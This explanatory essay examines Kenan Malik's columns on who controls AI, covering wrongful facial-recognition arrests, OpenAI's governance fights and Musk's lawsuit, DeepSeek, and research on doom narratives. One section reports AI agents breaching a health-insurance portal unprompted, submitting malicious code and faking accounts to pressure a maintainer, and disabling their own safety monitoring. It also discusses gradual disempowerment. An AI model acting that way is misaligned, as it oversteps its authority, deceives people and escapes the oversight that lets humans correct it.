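# Kenan Malik on who controls AI: tech companies, power and political choice

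## Kenan Malik and his columns on AI

Kenan Malik is a British writer, lecturer and broadcaster, and a columnist for the Observer, a London Sunday newspaper. He was born in India in 1960 and grew up in Manchester. According to his website, he studied neurobiology at the University of Sussex and then history and philosophy of science at Imperial College London. Most of his books deal with race and multiculturalism, from *The Meaning of Race* (1996) to *Not So Black and White* (2023). He has also written a history of ethics, *The Quest for a Moral Compass*, and a book on what science can tell us about human nature. In the 1980s he campaigned with far-left and antiracist groups. His relationship with the left changed after Iran's leader called for the killing of the novelist Salman Rushdie, and much of his campaigning since has been for free speech, secularism and scientific rationalism. These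 concerns carry over into his writing on AI. He approaches facial recognition through the case of a black man who was wrongly jailed, and he views proposals to restrict access to a technology much as he views censorship.

Malik argues that the dangers of AI lie with the people and institutions that build, own and use it. He says warnings of a machine takeover draw attention away from those people, which suits the powerful. He sees what a society does with AI as a political choice, and he wants citizens to make it together.

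### The terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Malik (2022) explained the mechanism in *Mimic, bullshitter and machine*, days after ChatGPT appeared. Training picks out statistical regularities in which words and phrases people tend to use together. Given the start of a sentence, the program can then predict the words likely to follow, and by repeating that step it can produce a paragraph or an essay. After this first stage, developers train the model further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

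Much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values, happens in that later stage. Malik's objection to alignment is about whose values those are.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to match or surpass humans at any intellectual task. Malik has used each half of this definition. In *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (2023), he took AGI to mean machines that can understand or learn any intellectual task a human can, and he treated superior intelligence as a further step. In *DeepSeek and the not-so-Sputnik moment* (2025), he described AGI as superintelligent machines that surpass human abilities on any cognitive task. The second standard is much higher, so anyone checking his scepticism about AGI against later events needs to know which one he meant.

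Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Malik mostly calls such fears fantasy.

The last term, open weights, describes a model whose weights have been published, so that others can download, run and modify it. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine a model's output. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Malik called it "open source" and thought that its low cost and openness might help democratise AI. "Open weights" is more exact, because DeepSeek published the weights but not the training data. Outsiders could run and modify R1, but they did not have everything they would need to rebuild it.

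### The columns in order

Malik reposts his columns on his blog, Pandaemonium, usually under his own titles. These are the main ones on AI, with their newspaper publication dates.

- 25 February 2018, *The need for an intelligent debate about artificial intelligence*: a reply to a report on malicious uses of AI, in which Malik worries about the proposed cures as well as the disease.
- 20 October 2019, *Our fears will be realised if we become afraid of technology*: optimists and pessimists alike treat technology as if it acted by itself.
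- 11 December 2022, *Mimic, bullshitter and machine*: ChatGPT is a remarkable mimic with no grasp of what its words mean.
- 11 June 2023, *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*: police jail a man on a false facial recognition match, and Malik holds the humans responsible.
- 26 November 2023, *Artificial intelligence and human exploitation*: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sacks and rehires its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Malik turns to the people who control AI.
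- 10 March 2024, *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*: Malik names the "Egbert manoeuvre", the claim that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond democratic pressure.
- 2 February 2025, *DeepSeek and the not-so-Sputnik moment*: a cheap Chinese model has punctured the mystique on which Silicon Valley's business depends.
- 3 August 2025, *Knowledge is more than a commodity*, in print as *AI thrives where thinking is devalued*: an essay on the value of knowledge and the place of AI, which opens with the books that working-class children were reading in 1940.

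Two other columns are less directly about who controls AI. In *Debating humans and machines*, Malik (2018) used IBM's Project Debater, a program that argues against human opponents, to ask how people differ from machines. In *Fantasy fears and real issues* (2022), he discussed Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In its headline for that column, the Observer identified AI's copying of human bias, rather than sentience, as the real worry.

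AI is a minor subject for Malik. He posted fourteen columns on his blog between mid-March and mid-June 2025, none of them about AI, and fifteen between early July and mid-October, of which only the August essay was about it. Searches turned up no column on AI after August 2025, but they also turned up none of the Observer's own pages, so a later one may well exist.

Nearly all of Malik's AI columns start from something in the news, such as a product launch, a lawsuit or a boardroom coup. None contains a detailed policy programme, and readers have to piece his argument together from short replies to other people's warnings and boasts. The two earliest columns on the list are the best place to begin, because Malik wrote them before chatbots came to dominate discussion of AI.

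### February 2018: the robot cleaner

In 2018 Malik responded to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and campaigning organisations in Europe and the US. He opens with one of its scenarios, in which a robot cleaner gets into Germany's finance ministry by blending in with the legitimate machines and does some ordinary cleaning. When its facial recognition software identifies the minister, it approaches her and sets off a concealed bomb.

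Malik gives these researchers more credit than he gives the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had said that full AI could end the human race, or Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had spoken of "summoning the demon". He compares apocalyptic fears to the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, which people either believe in or don't, with little room for rational debate. The 26 researchers considered only technology that already existed or would within five years. They described digital threats (more sophisticated phishing and hacking), physical threats (drones or robots used to cause harm) and political threats (new forms of surveillance, and fake videos that could manipulate opinion on an unheard-of scale).

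Malik concludes from that list that AI confronts societies with sharper forms of problems they already have, and that people should think of it as "clever bits of software" that do good or harm depending on who wields them. His later columns build on this conclusion, but he reaches it rather quickly. Researchers who look only five years ahead will find mostly familiar dangers, and their list can't settle whether an unfamiliar one lies further off. The comparison with the Horsemen is also shaky, because people can test claims about future machines against evidence as engineers build them, but can't test belief in the Last Judgment that way.

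Malik is more convincing on particular threats, such as deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face or words on another. In early 2018 people used the technique mainly for pornography, and Malik expected political fakes before long, such as Barack Obama "revealing" that he was born in Kenya. But he points out that Photoshop had been around for 30 years, and that the flood of doctored pictures had made the public better at spotting fakes and more sceptical of photographs. Fake news stories seldom relied on doctored photographs anyway. Malik attributes the success of fake news to social causes: a fragmented society, the erosion of a common public sphere, and people's readiness to accept any story that fits their worldview and reject any that doesn't.

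The social explanation accounts well for why a crude fake can succeed with an audience that wants to believe it. It does less to answer the researchers' worry about scale, which Malik quotes but doesn't address. A convincing Photoshop fake takes a skilled person some time, whereas software lets one person produce fakes in bulk, and a public that learned to doubt photographs one at a time may not cope as well. Malik also says little about the pornography, although it would have supported his argument better than the imaginary Obama video, because it involved a person already using software to wrong another person, without any superintelligence.

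Malik argues that the exploding cleaner scenario works only if the ministry has failed to check for explosives, and that a human could blow himself up in front of a minister just as a robot could. He calls this a failure of security, not technology. He grants that terrorists might well use drones or robots, but adds that the drones killing and maiming people at the time were mostly doing so in the name of the "war on terror". He says the authorities had panicked for two decades about high-tech weapons such as dirty bombs, while terrorists increasingly drove cars into crowds. This is a fair reading of the record up to 2018, but it overlooks the difference in risk to the attacker. A human who carries a bomb will probably die or go to prison, while someone who sends a robot may avoid both. That lower risk could mean more attackers, even if guards need to make the same checks.

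The column ends with its most characteristic argument. Malik thinks many of the proposed solutions are as troubling as the threats. People may come to accept more state surveillance to keep AI "safe", or agree, as the 26 researchers suggested, to restrict certain research findings to a few individuals and institutions. He asks whether anyone wants to live in such a society, and whether it might itself be a dystopia. He doesn't say how he would treat a finding that plainly helped attackers more than defenders, which is the hard case for anyone who supports openness.

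### October 2019: from Tunis to Hong Kong

The October 2019 column is about 300 words long and never mentions AI. It belongs on the list because its reasoning recurs in everything Malik later wrote about AI.

Malik begins with the Arab uprisings of 2011. Protesters coordinated on social media, commentators spoke of a "Twitter revolution" and a "Facebook revolution", and it briefly seemed that technology would put citizens in control. By 2019 that optimism had faded. That year Apple, under pressure from the Chinese government, withdrew an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police.

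Malik finds some truth in both the utopian and the pessimistic views. Social media help protesters communicate and spread information, but technology also helps the authorities snoop on citizens and control dissent. He argues that both camps treat technology "as if it possessed agency". This leads people to ask whether technology is good or bad, when he thinks the vital question is how citizens should organise themselves to make the best use of it. His example of the Hong Kong app supports this argument, since the protesters were let down by a company that gave in to government pressure, rather than by the app itself.

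Malik then argues that fear leads people to demand that social media companies police the internet more diligently, and to worry more about cybercrime than about state surveillance. He says this leaves users with less control over the technology they use and more estranged from it, so their fear helps bring about what they were afraid of. He doesn't document this mechanism or say how citizens might organise instead.

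One objection is that a tool can influence behaviour no matter who uses it. Malik had written about an example three months earlier, in *Twitter won't ruin the world. But constraining democracy would* (2019). Chris Wetherell, the developer who built Twitter's retweet button, had come to think that it rewarded extreme and polarising posts, because it let people pass on information they had not bothered to digest. If he is right, "for good or ill, depending on the user" is too simple, since the button shapes what millions of users do. Malik can accept this and still hold humans responsible, because people designed the button and can redesign it, but the responsibility then falls on designers as well as users. By June 2023 Malik had come to include designers, and his list of those to blame for a wrongful arrest starts with the people who created and trained the software.

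### What the early columns already contain

Malik had raised several of his later themes by the end of 2019, some in almost the same words. In March 2024 he returned to his 2018 claim that AI sharpens existing problems, calling the problems of AI "not existential, but social". His unease in 2018 about research reserved for a select few was an early form of what was later named the Egbert manoeuvre. In 2019 he complained about treating technology as an agent, and he later developed this objection using "moral outsourcing", the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury's phrase for blaming machines for decisions that humans made. In 2023 he returned to the question of how citizens should organise themselves, this time in relation to regulation. He wants people to see regulation as a way of shaping technology collectively, but fears they will see it as protection handed down from above.

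Malik's early columns largely leave out the technology company as a power in its own right. In 2018 he mentions Musk alongside Hawking as a man with apocalyptic fears, without asking how someone in the business might benefit from such fears. The surveillance that worries him is the state's. In 2019 he describes Apple giving in to a government and social media companies facing public demands. He focuses on the companies' own motives only after ChatGPT, and by 2024 he is accusing OpenAI of using fear of the technology as cover for secrecy. A reader of his blog had raised the matter in the only comment under the 2018 column, writing that malice was less of a worry than unintended consequences and AI's part in "the further concentration of power".

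## Why Malik blames people, not machines

### The arrest of Randal Quran Reid

Malik opens his June 2023 column with the arrest of Randal Quran Reid and argues that human decisions had more to do with Reid's imprisonment than AI did. Police pulled Reid over on a Georgia interstate the day after Thanksgiving in 2022, as he drove to his mother's home. As Fortune (2023) reported, they told him that Louisiana had a warrant out for him, though he said he had never been there. He spent six days in jail while his family paid thousands of dollars to lawyers in both states. The only evidence the police had against him was a mistaken facial recognition match.

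He lists five of those decisions. Later reporting gives the details, most fully in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to $200K*.

- People created the software and trained it. In this case they worked for Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against photographs it has gathered from the internet.
- People deployed it. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, gave Clearview a $25,000 contract in 2019. According to Reid's lawsuit, the office had no formal policy or training for using the software.
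- People accepted the match without question. A detective was looking for thieves who had taken expensive purses from a consignment shop, and nobody checked where Reid had been that day. Phone records later placed him in Georgia.
- People obtained an arrest warrant by claiming that "a credible source" had identified Reid. The detective's affidavit didn't mention facial recognition.
- People refused to doubt the identification when Reid protested. The sheriff's office withdrew the warrants after his lawyer pointed out physical differences between Reid and the man in the shop's video.

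Malik ends the list with "And so on", which covers at least two more people. A detective in Baton Rouge borrowed the identification and obtained a second warrant for a similar theft. And a single judge signed the Jefferson Parish warrants, for Reid and for two other people whom the office accused of the same theft before recalling their warrants too. (Malik places both thefts in New Orleans. The shop was in Metairie, a suburb.)

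Reid would probably have stayed free if any one of several people had done their job. He would also have stayed free if the software had not produced his name, so the software was a cause too, and "less to do with" is imprecise. Malik's claim is stronger if he means responsibility, because the detective, unlike the program, could have known better. In January 2023 the deputy chief of the sheriff's office reminded commanders that a match was only a lead and that they needed other evidence before making an arrest.

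The software's design does make the human mistakes more likely. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explain that these systems search a database for similar faces, so any innocent person they return will tend to look like the suspect. A detective who then compares the two photographs isn't making an independent check, and neither is a witness who views a lineup in which one face resembles the suspect far more than the others. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. Malik can answer that people designed the system and the lineup, but "unquestioningly" is a harsh description of a witness who honestly saw a resemblance.

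### Moral outsourcing

Malik thinks people who talk about AI too often do what Chowdhury called moral outsourcing. Somebody acts on a program's output, and others describe the result as the program's doing without mentioning the person who acted. He gives the example of headlines about "racist and sexist algorithms", which barely mention the people who make and use those algorithms.

Even people who want the police to answer for their mistakes often blame the machine. In 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon after a false facial recognition match, accusing him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* quotes Wessler, whose organisation is suing on Dillon's behalf, as saying that nobody should lose their freedom "because an algorithm got it wrong". Dillon's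 own complaint is much closer to Malik's view. He said the police relied on the technology "instead of doing their jobs and actually investigating". The lawsuit is also closer, as it accuses the police of letting an AI system "stand in for an investigation", according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

The choice of words affects the remedy, because anyone who blames the algorithm will ask for a more accurate one. Even an accurate program sometimes returns the wrong person, and what happens to that person then depends on the police. Under its settlement with another of the ACLU's clients, Detroit no longer lets officers seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo lineup, a rule that would help however accurate the software became.

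### Arrests and lawsuits since 2023

Malik wrote in 2023 that there had been few false arrests, and that everyone arrested in the US after a false match had been black. The number of known cases is still small. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases up to March 2026, while Yu and Wessler name 14 people. Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth, although he was already on the ACLU's list. Other cases are hard to find when police leave the software out of their paperwork, as they did with Reid.

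Malik's remark about race was already untrue when he made it. Most of the known victims are black, but Dillon is white, and so is Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. Police arrested her in June 2021, before Malik made the remark, but her case became widely known only afterwards.

The human failures have hardly changed. No detective tried to find out whether Williams could have been in Maryland when the frauds took place. In New York, police arrested a man who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

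The courts have been less consistent about who is responsible. In May 2025 Reid accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office, which admitted no fault. That August a federal judge dismissed a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had arrested over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the judge found the arrest "troubling for many reasons". But the victim had picked Woodruff's photograph from a lineup, and her lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

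In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed against the detective who had relied on a face recognition match to identify him as a check fraudster. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge said the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing.

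The Kentucky ruling fits Malik's argument well, since the judge focused on the person who used the software rather than the software itself. Woodruff's case is harder for him to explain because when many people each contribute a little to an injustice, each can blame the one before, and a court may find none of them liable. Malik doesn't say how much blame each person on his list deserves.

### Who cuts the jobs?

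Malik says little directly about AI and work. In the only sentence on the subject in his June 2023 column, he writes that people worry AI will "eliminate jobs", when governments and corporations, and the humans who run them, make the real decisions. This is plainly true of dismissals, since a manager has to decide on them. It is less clear whether it explains much about employment, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

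*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

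If AI is behind the French figures, employers there have mostly kept their existing staff and hired fewer young people. The technology doesn't require employers to put the burden on the young. They chose to, perhaps partly because French law makes permanent staff expensive to dismiss, in which case legislators are partly responsible too. The Canadian finding supports Malik in another way. Anyone who blames AI for the whole fall in youth hiring there is probably overstating its effect and leaving other causes unexamined.

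A good reply to Malik is that competition may leave a single employer with little choice, even though a manager formally decides to dismiss the workers. Suppose one firm uses AI to do its bookkeeping at a tenth of the cost and lowers its prices. A rival that keeps its bookkeepers may lose its customers, and then the bookkeepers lose their jobs anyway.

Malik partly answers this objection by naming governments as well as corporations. A government can set rules for a whole industry, so that no firm is at a disadvantage for following them, or it can tax the gains and pay for retraining. But he doesn't propose any of these measures, and governments compete with each other too.

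### Students who let AI think for them

In his August 2025 essay Malik applies the same reasoning to universities. He thinks a culture that already valued knowledge mainly for its uses made it easy for students to hand their thinking to AI. He takes seriously the common worry that students use chatbots to cheat and that the habit will weaken their ability to think, but he thinks it gets the order of events wrong. Patraic's *The prosperous AI where education has been devalued* reproduces the whole essay in garbled form, but the steps of the argument are still clear.

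Malik contrasts two official reports on British higher education. In 1963 the Robbins committee wanted to expand universities because it saw learning as a good in itself. In 2010 the Browne review justified higher education by the better wages, job satisfaction and economic growth it brings. Universities came to operate as businesses and cut subjects that didn't sell, such as history, music and classics. Malik asks why students shouldn't cheat if knowledge is a commodity they buy to pass an exam or get a job.

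Malik's counterexamples are working-class readers who had no exam to pass. He quotes GAW Tomlinson, a Nottinghamshire miner who read Chaucer and Darwin underground and was once so absorbed in a poem that he let tubs of coal crash into empty ones.

Malik gives a plausible reason why students might want to avoid thinking, but he is less convincing on why so many now do. Long before chatbots, students could pay someone to write their essays, but this carried some risk, and a chatbot removes most of the cost. Even a student who loves the subject can give in and use one at two in the morning before a deadline. Malik's explanation would look stronger if students on courses with no obvious market value handed over less of their thinking to chatbots, or if cheating were rarer in countries that treat university as a public good, but he offers no such comparison.

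### If machines do understand

In each of these cases Malik looks past the machine to the people behind it. He never sets out the general argument formally, but the June 2023 column contains something like this:

1. AI has "negligible understanding" of the real world, and AGI is a long way off.
2. There is no machine without a human, and there is unlikely ever to be one.
3. So when AI does harm, the people who built it, deployed it and relied on it are responsible.

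The first premise has not held up well. In 2023 Malik described ChatGPT as supremely good at "cutting and pasting text". In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that the main result comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Cutting and pasting text could not have produced these proofs, because they didn't exist yet.

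AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction at each step, now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their performance is still uneven. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. AGI has therefore probably not arrived, even in the weaker sense that Malik used in 2023, but the claim that it is "a long way" off is much harder to defend than it was.

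In the column, Malik uses the premise to argue that AI is less clever and less powerful than its makers say. That is a claim about what AI can do, so he can't defend it by replying that understanding is more than performance and that a program might prove a theorem without grasping what it means. Philosophers disagree about whether that reply is right, and test scores won't settle the question.

His conclusion about responsibility mostly holds without premise one. A hospital is responsible for its surgeons even though they understand their work very well, and a company has more reason to watch a capable agent it deploys than a feeble one. But the claim that humans *alone* are responsible does depend on premise one. A negligent surgeon shares the blame with the hospital, and a machine with real understanding might conceivably deserve some blame too, though the people who deployed it would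 still deserve their share.

### Agents that nobody instructed

"There is no machine without a human" is still true if it means that people build and run every machine, but AI agents have made it false if it means that a person chooses everything a machine does.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without being instructed to. The government didn't hear about the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The following month, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment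 failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

In Reid's case, a person was involved at every step and could have stopped. In the Medicare case, people decided to run the agent, but nobody decided on the breach. Malik's question can still be answered, but the fault here is carelessness about what an agent might do rather than a bad decision about a particular man.

Philosophers have argued that sometimes no one may be to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) reasoned that we hold people responsible only for what they can control, and that they can't control what they can't predict. Some machines learn as they operate, and neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will do. Since the machine can't bear responsibility either, nobody does. ABC News (October 2026) reported a recent example that comes close to this in *OpenAI says its AI agents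 disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

The usual reply, which fits Malik's position, is that people still chose to deploy a system they knew they couldn't predict. A tiger's owner can't foresee whom it will bite, but knows that it might bite someone. This reply gets stronger as incidents accumulate. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026), so it has been warned that they can misbehave. The reply is weaker when a new kind of harm first occurs. In that case, it may be fair to make the company pay for the damage without saying that anyone deserves blame.

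### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) raise a more difficult problem for Malik, one that doesn't require a machine to rebel. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions depend less on people, who lose the leverage that kept those institutions responsive. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, and whoever holds back may lose to a competitor. Companies that grow rich this way can also press governments for rules that speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose control permanently, which would make this an existential risk.

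This is the bookkeeping example on the scale of a whole society. Malik can again reply, correctly, that people chose every deployment. He also shares the fear that humans will become marginal, but he attributes that danger largely to fatalism, because people who see themselves as victims of machines leave more of the world to machines. Fatalism may be part of the cause, but competition seems the stronger part, because a firm can replace its staff to save money without anyone there being fatalistic.

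If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a person could be responsible for each step even though no one could have stopped the process alone. Malik would answer that citizens have to decide such things together. But they would have to do it fairly early, while governments and companies still needed them enough to listen.

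## Why Malik distrusts tech leaders' warnings

Malik thinks warnings of catastrophe help a few companies make the decisions about AI, leaving citizens little to decide together. He made this argument in three columns between November 2023 and February 2025, each of which began with trouble in the industry.

### November 2023: the sacking of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board sacked Sam Altman and took him back within a week. Malik saw in this a conflict between OpenAI's mission and its business, beyond any incompetence or clash of egos. Musk, Altman and others had founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would build AGI to benefit "humanity as a whole". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which later raised more than $11bn from Microsoft, while the non-profit kept full control. The directors therefore oversaw a business whose products some of its own people thought might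 end the world. ChatGPT's success sharpened the conflict because slowing down would now cost far more.

Malik assumed that OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman because it feared rogue AI. That now looks doubtful. The board said at the time that Altman had not been candid with it, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted him out, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

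Altman's return is better evidence for Malik's argument. O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that Microsoft had no formal control over OpenAI's board but offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and most of the directors who had sacked him resigned. The non-profit formally had full control but couldn't use it against the company that supplied its money and computers.

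Malik argued that a few people already exercise power to the detriment of the majority, and that technology helps them consolidate it. In his view, it suits them to present problems "as technological rather than social", and as lying in the future rather than the present.

### March 2024: King Egbert

The Egbert manoeuvre is named after a character in H.G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Wells imagined atomic bombs small enough to carry in a handbag. After a catastrophic war, a world government that nobody voted for brings peace, and England's King Egbert remarks that the governed "will show their consent by silence". Malik places the novel in a period when many educated people doubted whether the working class should have the vote. He sees the same disdain in the biologist Richard Dawkins, who complained after the Brexit referendum that "unqualified simpletons" had to make such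 a complex decision.

Malik's main modern example is OpenAI, which kept the workings of ChatGPT's model secret. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, justified the secrecy by pointing to the harm that malicious people might do. Malik replies that fear of the technology has become "the cover for creating a shield from scrutiny". OpenAI's founders had once expressed a view closer to Malik's. When the journalist Steven Levy asked them in 2015 whether they might be empowering Dr Evil, Altman answered that Dr Evil would gain more if only a few people controlled the technology.

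Wells is an awkward choice for this argument, because atomic bombs turned out to be real. Democracies keep the designs secret, and hardly anyone wants them published. But elected governments control the bombs, and voters can remove those governments. Egbert's rule is objectionable because nobody can vote him out. Malik's definition of the manoeuvre covers both restricted access and escape from democratic pressure, and he doesn't consider whether a society might sometimes accept restricted access while keeping democratic pressure in place.

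### The emails and Musk's lawsuit

Malik wrote the column just after Musk sued OpenAI for putting profit ahead of the public good. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing some of its founders' emails. In one exchange, from January 2016, Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever told him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

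Malik takes the emails as proof that the whole board had agreed from the beginning that OpenAI couldn't be open. That overstates what they show. Sutskever was writing about the future, and the rest of his sentence, which OpenAI left out of its post, says that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Those words could have helped Malik's argument, since they suggest that openness too was partly a tactic.

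The rest of the email is less helpful to Malik's argument. Sutskever was discussing an article which warned that openly shared AI might let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build a dangerous system. He took the danger seriously in private, almost seven years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had no product to protect. So OpenAI didn't invent the fear to cover for commercial secrecy, though it may later have found the fear useful for that purpose.

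Malik called the lawsuit a power struggle within Silicon Valley rather than an attempt at accountability. There is good evidence of a power struggle. According to OpenAI, when the founders discussed a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. OpenAI was defending itself, but Musk's own emails from that September also show that he expected initial control, though he said this would soon change. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told him they feared an "AGI dictatorship", and in the same message told Altman they couldn't fully trust his judgement. By the time Musk sued, he had started a competitor, xAI.

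The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that, after three weeks of evidence, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case on 18 May. Musk had wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150bn to OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

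Nobody ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, the Washington Examiner reported in *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its decision, according to Fortune (2026).

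Malik may well be right about Musk's motives, but the struggle did produce some accountability. It made the founders' private messages public and made powerful people answer questions in court. However, it left the most important question to chance, because the outcome depended on whether one rival had filed in time.

### February 2025: DeepSeek

When DeepSeek released R1, technology shares plunged. Malik thought R1 was no cleverer than existing chatbots and just as prone to make things up. He argued that it mattered because DeepSeek had built it at a fraction of the cost and with inferior chips, after the US had banned sales of the best ones to China. Silicon Valley had portrayed AI as a miraculous accomplishment and its own leaders as prophets, and DeepSeek had made that accomplishment look ordinary. Malik says that Silicon Valley's "business model depends on hype", which brings in investment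 and political influence.

Malik supports this with a list of bold predictions, some of which deserved his scorn. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had said almost a decade earlier that countries should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years. Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But Malik's list of fantasies also included Altman's forecast that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and AI now writes most of the leading companies' code.

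DeepSeek didn't put investors off for long. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic had sold about $81bn of shares and that investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Malik could reply that the hype still works. Another explanation is that a cheap equivalent of last year's model does limited damage to a company whose customers will pay for the latest one.

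### Who gains from the warnings?

In these columns, Malik conflates three claims about tech leaders' warnings, though any of them could be true without the others. He thinks the warnings are self-serving, that they divert attention from present harms, and that they are used to justify secrecy.

The companies' lobbying gives Malik ample reason to question their motives. In May 2023 Altman urged US senators to license powerful AI. A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, partly by arguing that general-purpose systems like its own weren't high-risk in themselves. Anthropic's record is mixed too. Its draft bill leaked in 2026, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger in some ways than the existing proposal in Congress and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it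 would have overridden so much state law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that two months later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year before. A hypocrite would behave like this, but so would somebody who sincerely fears the technology and thinks that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. We therefore can't tell from the company's conduct whether Amodei is sincere.

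Warnings from people with no company to protect are a bigger problem for Malik's argument. In May 2023 hundreds of people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed, but so did Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal whose research also helped make modern AI possible. Hinton was wrong about radiologists and may be wrong about extinction, but that would be a mistake of judgement, which Malik's argument about commercial motives doesn't explain.

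O'Sullivan offers a different explanation: rich donors who worry about superintelligence have paid for research on it and helped place believers in government. This may account for the spread of the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

### Do the warnings distract people?

Malik is not alone in thinking that talk of doomsday distracts from AI's present harms. The editors of *Nature* made the same complaint in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the US and 1,500 in the UK. Participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing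 various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

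In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They ran a third, larger experiment partly to check such results, and the drop didn't reappear.

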